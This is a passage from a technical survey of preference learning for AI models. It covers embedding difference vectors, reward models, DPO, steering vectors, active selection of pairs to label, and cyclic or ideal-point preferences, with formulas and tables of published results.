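Later work found plain similarity scores too noisy to use alone for finer tasks. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on robot manipulation and navigation, reports that these scores gave unreliable rewards and made training unstable. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores alone could not teach a simulated arm tasks like opening a drawer.

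Ghosh and colleagues therefore use the scores as a quick first guess. In each pair of short clips, they label the one with the higher total similarity to the task description as preferred, then train a separate reward model on these labels. If the reward model's prediction broadly matches a label, the method keeps the label. If the model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, the method reverses it. Some of the pairs in between go to a more reliable judge, whose answers are also used to train small extra layers on top of the frozen embeddings.

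This matched a standard method that relies entirely on the judge's labels, with 50–80% fewer labels. Reusing the adapted embeddings on a related task increased the reduction to 75–90%. The judge can be a person or a larger AI model, but Ghosh and colleagues report no experiments with human annotators. They also use plain cosine similarity, so we don't know whether a baseline description would reduce the number of labels further.

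### Feedback on text

All of these experiments involve robots or simulated control tasks. Research on written feedback for language models has mostly taken other approaches. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and sorts training methods into four groups by how much of the feedback they keep. The groups range from methods that train on the full text of a critique to methods that reduce the feedback to a single number. None of the four groups consists of methods that add the embedding of feedback to the embedding of an output.

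Data for such a test should be easy to find. Some of the methods that Tayal and colleagues describe use a first response, a critique of it, and a revised response, the same kind of triple that Yang and colleagues used to train their encoders. A researcher could subtract the first response's embedding from the revision's and check whether the difference points the same way as the critique's embedding. They could also check whether adding the critique's embedding to the first response's gives a result near the revision's.

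Addition would probably work better for comments that require a similar change to most responses, such as "Be more concise." A single vector cannot represent the correction required by "The third step is wrong," because that correction is different in every response. The robot experiments avoided this problem because their sentences described only a few measurable features.

Keeping the feedback as text also avoids the problem, because the model can read the comment and the response together. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of Decomposed Reward Models) proposes feedback-conditional policies. The method collects responses and written feedback on them, then trains a language model to produce each response given its prompt and feedback. A user can then put the feedback they would like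 to give, such as "correct and clear", before a new prompt, and the model writes a response likely to receive it.

If training succeeds, the probability of response o to prompt x, given feedback c, is

π(o | x, c) = π₀(o | x) · p(c | x, o) / p(c | x),

where π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the response would receive that feedback. A response becomes more likely to the extent that it would attract the requested comment. Hirota and colleagues' formula also gives the probability of a comment on a particular output, but theirs depends on a dot product, while here the comment and response can interact in any way the language model can learn.

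Luo and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-5-nano writing the feedback. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8%, then to 38.7% after further rounds in which the model answered under positive feedback, received new comments and trained on them. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trained on numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano, reached a similar 38.4%.

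The model had learned to write responses that matched the feedback it was given. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems when given entirely positive feedback and 17.1% when given entirely negative feedback. Feedback that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of responses containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%.

In this approach, the language model learns what kinds of response attract what kinds of comment, but users still have to say which comment they want. Yang and colleagues solve a somewhat different problem, in which a robot's reward model learns from 20 comments what one person wants.

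Keeping feedback as text also doesn't prevent training from pushing a trait too far. When the requested feedback praised conciseness, short responses received more of this praise, so training on them made the next responses even shorter, and the process became unstable. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the feedback they requested, responses grew steadily longer.

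## Using preference directions to train and steer models

A preference direction w can improve outputs without changing the model that writes them. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score w · φ(x, y). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 32 responses typically scores about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 about 3.0. Further gains therefore soon require many more responses.

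Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely in the first place. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the model before this training. The new model π maximises

E[w · φ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the average is over the new model's own responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

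π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w · φ(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical.

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of response A over response B by exp(w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)) / β), so the embeddings matter only through their difference. If A scores 2 points higher than B and β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7. If β is 0.1, the factor is almost 500 million. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training.

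The formula can also be solved for the reward, which gives β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The prompt term cancels, leaving the loss

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))),

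where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. DPO therefore trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How optimisation exploits errors in w

Suppose the embeddings of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix C. The reweighted distribution is then also normal with the same covariance, but its mean shifts by Cw/β. Outputs therefore move most in directions where w is large and the reference model's responses already vary a lot. Even a perfect w has side effects, such as making responses longer when it rewards friendliness, if the model's friendlier responses also tend to be longer.

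The earlier example with length and tone shows what happens when w is wrong. The mean difference vector was (0.25, 0.2), while the direction that ranked every pair correctly was (0, 5). Suppose length and tone are uncorrelated in the reference model's responses, with variances of 4 and 0.04. Training on the mean difference with β = 1 raises length by 1 and tone by only 0.008. The reward computed from the mean difference rises by 0.25, but if (0, 5) is what people care about, the true score rises by only 0.04.

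Best-of-n sampling often picks a response that w scores too highly. If estimated and true scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the response picked from 500 is about 3.0 standard deviations above average in estimated score but only about 1.8 in true score.

In these examples, the true score rises less than expected but does not fall. Over-optimisation usually refers to a worse outcome, where quality starts to decline while the reward keeps rising. This can happen when the true preference is curved. For example, people may like a fairly detailed answer and dislike a very long one, but a linear reward that increases with length has no maximum. Only the penalty and the range of responses the reference model can write limit how far the optimisation goes.

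Experiments on frozen embeddings give only indirect evidence about how soon this decline begins. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) trained small neural networks on frozen embeddings, used them to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with a stronger reward model. They did not vary the number of responses, so the results cannot show whether quality would have peaked with fewer. Sun and colleagues found that averaging several small heads helps when labels are noisy, which suggests that optimisation exploits individual heads' errors.

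### Adding a vector to hidden states

Another way to use a preference direction is to add it to the model's hidden states. At the last layer, this is exponential reweighting of single tokens with a linear reward. A language model gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(h · e_y), where h is the last hidden state and e_y is that token's output vector. Adding a preference direction d to h therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(d · e_y), up to normalisation.

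A fixed vector added at the last layer favours the same tokens in every context. A vector added earlier passes through the remaining layers, so its effect can depend on context. This may help explain why *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found intermediate layers more effective for steering than early or late ones.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to general preference data. Its method, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF), first trains a model to tell good responses from bad ones. In one version, a single model learns to write preferred responses under one instruction and dispreferred responses under another. In the other, one copy of the model trains on preferred responses and a second on dispreferred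 ones.

Liu and colleagues then run the same response through the model under both conditions and subtract the hidden states at each token. Because the text is the same, differences in length or wording between two responses cannot directly affect the result. They can still affect it indirectly if the models learned during training that preferred responses are longer. Finally, the researchers train a small LoRA adapter to shift the original model's hidden states by a multiple of these hidden-state differences.

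Liu and colleagues tested RAHF on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| RAHF, single model | 87.4 |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0 |
| DPO | 83.7 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | 73.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 44.7 |

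The reinforcement learning baseline scored so far below simple fine-tuning that it was probably badly tuned, so DPO is a better comparison. Human judges preferred the single-model version of RAHF in 41% of its comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO in 21%, and rated the rest as ties. These results support using differences between hidden states as a training signal. They don't show that one fixed direction would be enough, because the differences vary from token to token and the adapter's effect depends on the input.

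### Steering vectors learned from preference pairs

A simpler method is to add the same steering vector for every prompt. *VSPO* (2026) has a stronger model rewrite a small model's responses in two opposite ways, averages the difference in hidden states between the two versions, and uses the result to perturb the small model during reinforcement learning. The rewriting keeps the two versions similar in other respects, which reduces unrelated variation.

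Developers must also choose which layer and token position to take the vector from. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) picks the candidate with the largest projection onto the average hidden state of the chosen responses. This criterion is questionable because that average also includes what the chosen and rejected responses share. A candidate could score well by pointing along this shared part, which subtraction is supposed to remove.

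Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO) learns the vector v directly by adapting the DPO loss. *Neural steering vectors* gives the loss for a pair as

−log σ(dβ log(π_dv(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x)) − dβ log(π_dv(y⁻|x) / π(y⁻|x))),

where π is the original model, π_dv is the same model with dv added at one layer, and d is randomly 1 or −1. Adding v should therefore favour the target response, and subtracting it should favour the opposite response. Unlike the mean difference, v is trained for its effect on the model's output probabilities.

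The multiplier applied to the vector still matters. *Neural steering vectors* tested multipliers from −20 to 20 and found that steering was stable between −2 and 2, judging by how probable the text was and how strongly the model favoured the target response. *Why Steering Works* (2026) tracks preference and general usefulness separately as the multiplier changes. In its tests, an objective that modelled the trade-off between the two gave more balanced improvements than a DPO-based method following BiPO.

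Other methods change the form of the vector or the loss. *YaPO* (2026) learns the vector in the feature space of a frozen sparse autoencoder, then corrects for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes RePS, which drops the reference model from the loss. RePS promotes a concept by adding the vector to the hidden state, and suppresses the concept by removing the hidden state's component along the vector.

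### Direct preference optimisation as steering

DPO changes a model's weights, but the result might still resemble adding a single vector. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set out an argument for this that they attribute to Raina and colleagues (2025). If two responses differ in a single next token, the gap between their log-probabilities is

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h(x) · (e_y⁺ − e_y⁻).

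The most direct way to widen this gap is to move the hidden state h along e_y⁺ − e_y⁻, a difference vector between the output vectors of the two tokens. If this direction were roughly the same for all training pairs, DPO would have approximately the effect

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd*,

where h₀ is the original hidden state and d* is one fixed direction.

The equation for a single pair does not imply a common direction across pairs. If one pair first differs at "Sure" and "Sorry", and another at "The" and "A", the equation gives two different directions. For longer responses, it applies only at the first token where they differ, because after that the model is continuing two different texts. As Jafari and colleagues point out, the common direction depends on an additional local approximation. DPO also changes hidden states only by changing weights that all prompts share, so the hidden states may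 not take the most direct route.

Researchers can test the claim by comparing hidden states before and after DPO on many prompts. If it is right, most of the change should lie along one direction, and adding the average change to the original model's hidden states should reproduce most of DPO's effect on its outputs.

Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank adapters on a model's attention layers, with data covering many concepts, and then measured how the adapters shifted hidden states when the model was asked to express each concept. The average shift was close to the usual mean-difference steering vector for some concepts but not for others. They note that a low similarity doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. Averaging over prompts also hides any variation between them, so a high similarity wouldn't prove that the shift is constant.

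The adapters also steered well on concepts not in the training data. On the AxBench benchmark, they scored higher overall than prompting in all six models tested. For example, Gemma-2-2B's overall score rose from 1.05 to 1.51 out of 2. But its score for following the original instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47, and this score also fell in four of the other models. A fixed vector trained on the same pairs would be a better baseline than prompting for testing whether the shift needs to depend on context.

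### Choosing which pairs to label

Difference vectors can also help identify which pairs are worth labelling before any training. Shen and colleagues use a small neural network to score frozen embeddings of prompts and responses. The network's last layer is linear, so they calculate the difference vector z from the features just before that layer. They then look for the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information from earlier, Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ, using the network's current predictions for p.

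Finding the best batch exactly would require comparing an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues use an approximation that amounts to scoring each pair separately by

p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z,

where M is the Fisher information of all the candidates together. Pairs that differ in unusual directions get high scores. However, two nearly identical pairs can both be selected, since neither score takes account of the other pair being in the batch.

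In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, chose 125 to 1,000 pairs, had an existing reward model label them, and retrained the network. Across three language models and both halves of HH-RLHF, the Fisher method and a variant that also counted earlier labels produced more accurate and more consistent rankings than the alternatives, which included choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest predicted gap in reward. The paper reports these results as learning curves and doesn't give an overall number for how many labels the method saves. Smaller batches worked better because the network could update its predictions more often. The labels came from a reward model, so it's unclear how well the method would work with human annotators, who may find the most uncertain pairs hardest to judge.

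*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses all the questions in advance. The method leaves out p(1 − p) and maximises the determinant of the average zzᵀ, so it needs no predictions. In the paper's example, only one question in the set provides information about a particular feature. Random selection would rarely pick that question, but the method asks it often enough to learn the feature's weight. A strategy of this kind did worse than the Fisher method in Shen and colleagues' tests.

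Mukherjee and colleagues study a related setting in which people rate each item. They prove that the largest squared prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of questions asked. With 2,048 coordinates, d² is about 4.2 million, so the guarantee is of little use for datasets of ordinary size. The method may still work well if most of the useful variation lies in far fewer dimensions.

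Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, use the simpler rule of labeling pairs whose responses have dissimilar embeddings. They average the last-layer hidden states over each response, without its prompt, and compute the cosine similarity between the two averages in each pair. On HH-RLHF, they trained three language models with DPO on the least similar half of the pairs, the most similar half, or a random half.

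The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the same model before DPO.

| Model and data | Random half | Most similar half | Least similar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, harmless | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-2.8B, harmless | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmless | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Phi-1.5, helpful | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B, helpful | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
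| Llama 2 7B, helpful | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The least similar half did best in every row, but its lead over the random half was never more than 0.05. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts, with a standard error of 0.042 to 0.045, so no single lead is convincing, though the consistent pattern across rows is somewhat better evidence. (Zhang and colleagues give a 90% margin of error of 0.0074, which appears to be a mistake for 0.074.) Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the method saves 28% to 65% of labels, based on how quickly DPO widened the gap in reward between chosen and rejected test responses.

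The likely reason is that similar responses are harder to tell apart. When GPT-4 relabelled samples of 200 pairs, it agreed with the original labels more often on dissimilar pairs. The Fisher method also tends to favour large differences, but it gives little weight to pairs whose outcome is already predictable. REAL doesn't discount predictable pairs, so it can select pairs that differ greatly but whose labels add no new information.

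### Estimating the strength of a preference

Movva and colleagues used an SAE feature to decide which labels on LMArena to reverse. A direction can also add information to labels without changing them. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate how much safer the chosen response is than the rejected one. To find this direction, a language model without safety training writes a harmful answer to each of a set of harmful questions, and a template such as "I cannot answer that" supplies a harmless one. The safety direction is the average difference between the two answers' hidden states at the last token.

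They then project the difference vector of each pair in a preference dataset onto this direction, sort the results into ten equal-sized groups, and assign margins m from 0.1 to 1. The reward model trains on the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m),

which requires a larger gap in reward where the direction indicates a larger gap in safety. Even the lowest group gets a positive margin, so the method never questions a label.

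Feng and colleagues compared this method with training without margins and with training that used margins from an ensemble of three separately trained reward models. The table shows the gain in accuracy over training without margins, averaged across four reward models.

| Dataset | Margins from the direction | Margins from the ensemble | Time for the direction | Time for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
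| Harmless half of HH-RLHF | 2.05 points | 1.89 points | 23 minutes | 75–276 minutes |
| Safe-RLHF | 2.34 points | 2.62 points | 21 minutes | 72–252 minutes |

The direction works about as well as the ensemble and is much faster. Its benefits ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points on Safe-RLHF and depended on which language model supplied the hidden states. When a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model supplied them, the two smallest reward models did worse than they did without margins.

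The improved reward models also picked better responses in best-of-n sampling, particularly when n was 128 or 256. When n was 32 or 64, they sometimes picked answers that were harmless but irrelevant to the question. The safety direction may contribute to this. Its harmless examples were all template refusals, so it could partly represent refusing to answer, which would reward safe answers even when they are useless.

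### Spreading a few labels across a large dataset

A preference direction can also supply the preference labels used for training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) presents a method for communities that cannot afford to label tens of thousands of response pairs. The method uses 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe that tells chosen responses from rejected ones, based on hidden states from layers just after the middle of a language model. The probe then labels up to 50,000 new pairs by picking the response with the higher score in each, and the language model is trained on these labels.

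On HH-RLHF, the probes were correct on about 57–62% of pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the limit, because annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs. But fine-tuned reward models have reached 70% on this dataset, so higher accuracy is possible.

Galatolo and Beloucif's main test was whether 50,000 rough labels from a probe train a better model than the 500 human labels used to train the probe. They trained models on each set with DPO, then had another language model compare the models' responses to 500 prompts. They also increased the number of human labels for the model trained directly on them, while still training the probe on 500. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons the probe-labelled model won, followed by the percentage it lost.

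| Model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47 / 29 | 47 / 41 | 35 / 56 | 36 / 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 / 38 | 33 / 39 | 30 / 56 | 26 / 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 / 30 | 40 / 34 | 33 / 51 | 27 / 62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34 / 30 | 36 / 30 | 30 / 43 | 27 / 59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28 / 30 | 29 / 27 | 15 / 47 | 13 / 60 |

With the probe, 500 labels are as useful as roughly 1,000 to 2,500 without it, which helps when labels are scarce. But the probe can't replace a large dataset for DPO, where models trained on 50,000 human labels beat the probe-labelled models at every size.

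In these experiments, a direction's mistakes also hurt the model trained on its labels. The smallest Qwen model trained this way won 17% of comparisons with its counterpart trained on 50,000 human labels and lost 63%. Label smoothing, which treats each label as probably correct instead of certain, reduced the losses to 33%. Losses were lowest when smoothing treated labels as 60% reliable, close to the probe's actual accuracy of 58%. Most of the avoided losses became ties rather than wins.

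IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, may tolerate wrong labels better, but the evidence is weak. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on probe labels beat those trained on 50,000 human labels at three of the five sizes. But on the other two datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, they lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. Random labels contain no information about preferences, so IPO training was probably harming the models in these cases.

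For small models, a probe can be more useful than asking the model to judge the responses. Qwen 3 0.6B chose the preferred response about half the time on all three datasets, while a probe on its hidden states reached 58–75% on the same pairs. Larger models were better judges on some datasets, such as Nectar, where Qwen 3 14B scored 90% and the small model's probe scored 75%.

### Choosing rejected images

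For models that read images, DPO can hold the text response fixed and train the model to make it more likely with the matching image than with a wrong one. Many methods use only one wrong image, such as a cropped copy, which may teach the model to avoid only one kind of mistake. Li and colleagues (who did not write *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*) use difference vectors to select several wrong images that differ from the matching one in various ways.

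One method embeds the prompt and the images with CLIP, then multiplies every coordinate of an image's embedding by every coordinate of the prompt's. The difference vector is the result for the correct image minus the result for a wrong one. The multiplication keeps the prompt from canceling out in the subtraction, so the same two images give different vectors for different prompts.

A sparse autoencoder with 128 features then analyses each vector. Candidates score higher when their features are strongly active or when the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly. The method picks three images one at a time, giving a bonus to candidates whose features differ from those of the images already chosen. During training, importance weights correct for not sampling the images in proportion to how strongly the model currently favours them.

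Li and colleagues used more than 5,000 training examples, with the wrong images drawn from COCO, a large photo collection. The fairest baseline is the same training with three random COCO images. The hallucination rates below are from MMHal-Bench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in an image.

| Model | Before training | Text-only DPO | Random wrong images | Selected wrong images |
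|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 13.5% |

Selected images gave better results than random ones for all three models, but the differences were only three to five answers on the 96-question benchmark. For the larger Qwen model, ordinary DPO on text did as well as training with selected images. Accuracy on POPE, a larger test of whether models can tell which objects are present in an image, was 0.3 to 1.3 points higher with selected images than with random ones.

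It is also unclear how much the sparse features contribute. The method is designed to favour images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, which are the ones its features describe least well. Choosing three images with very different CLIP embeddings might work equally well, and would be a useful comparison.

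## Preferences that a single fixed direction cannot represent

Most of the methods described so far apply one preference direction to every pair. Some preferences don't fit any single direction, however many pairs a developer collects. Preferences can form a cycle, peak at a moderate amount of some quality, depend on the request, or differ from person to person. Researchers have tried a different solution for each of these cases.

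### Cycles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The difference vectors φ(A) − φ(B), φ(B) − φ(C) and φ(C) − φ(A) add up to zero. For any w, the three values of w · z also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

A nonlinear head has the same problem, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero for any score r. If the three pairs occur equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so every prediction is 50%.

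Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the General Preference Model to deal with this. (They are a different group from the developers of REAL.) The model turns each response, read together with its prompt, into a vector, and compares two responses with a product instead of a subtraction. If A has the vector a = (a₁, a₂) and B has b = (b₁, b₂), the score for A over B is

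s(A, B) = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂,

and the probability of preferring A is σ(s(A, B)). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. With more coordinates, the model applies the formula to each pair of coordinates and adds up the results, using weights that depend on the prompt.

If every vector has the form (1, r), the score is r(A) − r(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If every vector has length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from B to A. Suppose A is at 0 degrees, B at 240 and C at 120. Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal sin 120°, or about 0.87, so the model predicts a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which raises each probability to more than 99.9%.

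The new score is still a difference vector measured along a direction, but the direction is no longer fixed. With z = a − b,

s(A, B) = (−a₂, a₁) · z,

where (−a₂, a₁) is A's own vector turned by 90 degrees. Each response therefore has its own preference direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They switched the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Bradley–Terry models give each response a single score, so they can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right. The experiment shows that the General Preference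 Model can represent cycles, but the cycles were artificial.

The evidence from ordinary preference data is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B, average accuracy was 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the best version of the new model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 90.6% and 91.9%. Cycles are unlikely to explain these gains, because RewardBench mostly tests separate pairs, and a single score can in principle rank any set of separate pairs correctly. The extra coordinates may instead have made the model easier to train.

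The General Preference Model's advantage over Bradley–Terry almost disappeared in a later comparison, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used the same two base models, similar training data and RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four responses. Bradley–Terry scored 55.9% with Gemma and 70.1% with Llama, and the best versions of the General Preference Model scored 56.4% and 70.1%.

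Using the General Preference Model to train a language model also made responses longer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Bradley–Terry in four settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where another language model judges responses. After three rounds of training, the General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all four settings, but the lower one in all four after correcting for length. In one setting, its win rate was 45.6%, compared with 42.1% for Bradley–Terry, and its length-corrected win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0%.

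### One response that beats a whole cycle

Huang and colleagues point out another difficulty, which arises when a fourth response, D, is better than all three responses in the cycle. In the example with angles of 120 degrees, the vectors for A, B and C add up to zero, so D's scores against them also add up to zero. D therefore cannot beat all three.

Four coordinates are enough to solve this, because the first two can hold the cycle and the other two can hold an ordinary score that puts D on top. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. This result can only apply to more complicated patterns of preferences, because a simple cycle of any length fits in two coordinates.

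Their own model, called Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, adds the two kinds of score explicitly:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (skew-symmetric product of A and B).

The product is bounded because the vectors have length 1, so a large enough r lets one response beat every response in a cycle. On artificial data with a cycle and one dominant response, the hybrid learned faster and ended up more accurate than a General Preference Model with four coordinates. Four coordinates can represent this pattern, so the hybrid probably did better because it is easier to train.

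On RewardBench 2, the hybrid scored 57.6% with Gemma and 71.0% with Llama, only about one point above the best alternatives. With Llama, removing parts of a slightly larger version of the hybrid raised its score by up to 0.6 points, so differences of this size may be noise.

### How common cycles are

A group can have cyclic preferences even if everyone in it is consistent, a result called the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under standard assumptions, that a reward model can capture a group's preferences over a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

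*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these cycles occur among professional designers. For each prompt, five designers ranked four AI-generated images on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. Depending on the criterion, the majority's preferences contained a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts. Random rankings would produce cycles for 21%. When Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size from older datasets, the rate was 11% for types of sushi, 15% for films, and 6% for photo-style AI images.

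Those rates probably overstate how cyclic the wider population's preferences are, since majority votes among only five people can form a cycle by chance. The designers' own choices contained no cycles across 3,600 rankings, but the designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some inconsistencies.

Cycles also occur in the choices of AI judges, which often label preference data in place of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These cycles may arise in a similar way to the Condorcet paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices can reflect several rankings, each consistent on its own, which produce cycles when researchers pool the model's repeated answers.

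Whether to represent a cycle depends on what caused it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of inconsistent labels, corrects those labels or gives them less weight, and keeps a Bradley–Terry model. This is reasonable if most cycles come from mistakes, but it would also remove cycles that reflect real preferences.

### Too much of a good thing

People often want a moderate amount of something, such as detail in an answer. The ideal-point model represents this by assuming that a person prefers whichever output lies closer to an ideal point u. If the utility of an output is minus its squared distance from u, the gap between outputs with embeddings a and b is

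−‖u − a‖² + ‖u − b‖² = 2u · (a − b) + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

The first term is a linear score with 2u as the preference direction. The other two terms compare the squared lengths of the embeddings, a comparison that no fixed direction can represent in general.

For example, suppose the only coordinate is the amount of detail and a person's ideal is 4. They prefer 3 to 1, with a utility gap of 16 + 1 − 9 = 8, and 5 to 8, with a gap of −24 + 64 − 25 = 15. The difference vectors are 2 and −3, so any w that ranks one pair correctly gets the other wrong. The linear term alone gives −24 for the second pair, which is the wrong sign.

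The gap can also be written as

2(u − m) · z, where m = (a + b)/2.

The right direction for a pair runs from the midpoint between the two outputs towards the ideal, and it reverses when both outputs are past the ideal. If the ideal is far from all the outputs, this direction hardly changes between pairs, and a fixed w works well. A direction fitted to short answers may therefore rank other short answers correctly but fail on long ones.

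If all embeddings have the same length, the last two terms cancel and the linear score is exact. Many text-embedding models scale their outputs to length 1. However, Blair and colleagues assume that only some dimensions of an embedding represent a person's stance on a topic, and they place the ideal point within those dimensions. Two embeddings with the same total length can have different lengths within those dimensions, so the two terms do not always cancel.

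A simple repair is to add ‖φ‖² to the embedding as another coordinate, which makes the utility linear again, apart from a constant. In the example, the difference vectors become (2, 8) and (−3, −39), and the weights (8, −1) give the correct gaps of 8 and 15. The repair works only if the original coordinates measure the right qualities on a suitable scale.

PAL, a method from 2024, learns ideal points instead. In one version, each person's ideal point is a mixture of a few shared points, and a small neural network transforms the embeddings before measuring distances. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared PAL with a single preference direction on the same frozen embeddings in *LoRe*. For people outside the training data, PAL was 4.9 points more accurate in one test on Reddit summaries, but 0.5 points less accurate when both methods had more training data. On PRISM it was 2.0 points less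 accurate. PAL also personalises its scores, so these results do not isolate the effect of using distances. The next section covers an experiment that compares distances and inner products more directly.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

If φ embeds only the response, the difference vector between two texts is the same for every prompt. No fixed w can therefore score the shorter text higher when a user asks for a summary and the longer one higher when a user asks for an essay.

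Appending the prompt's embedding t does not help, because it cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying by it does. If ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates, then

w · (t ⊙ (a − b)) = (w ⊙ t) · (a − b).

The preference direction is now w ⊙ t, which changes with the prompt. If one coordinate of the response embeddings measures length, and the matching coordinate of t is positive for essays and negative for summaries, a single w with a positive value in that coordinate gives higher scores to long essays and short summaries.

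Zhu and colleagues used this product in a model of designers' preferences. They embedded the prompts and images with a frozen two-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained small neural networks on top. Their best network takes the embeddings of the prompt and both images, the difference between the image embeddings, its absolute value, and the product t ⊙ (a − b). It reached an accuracy of 0.611, which is 0.028 above the best network that scored each image separately.

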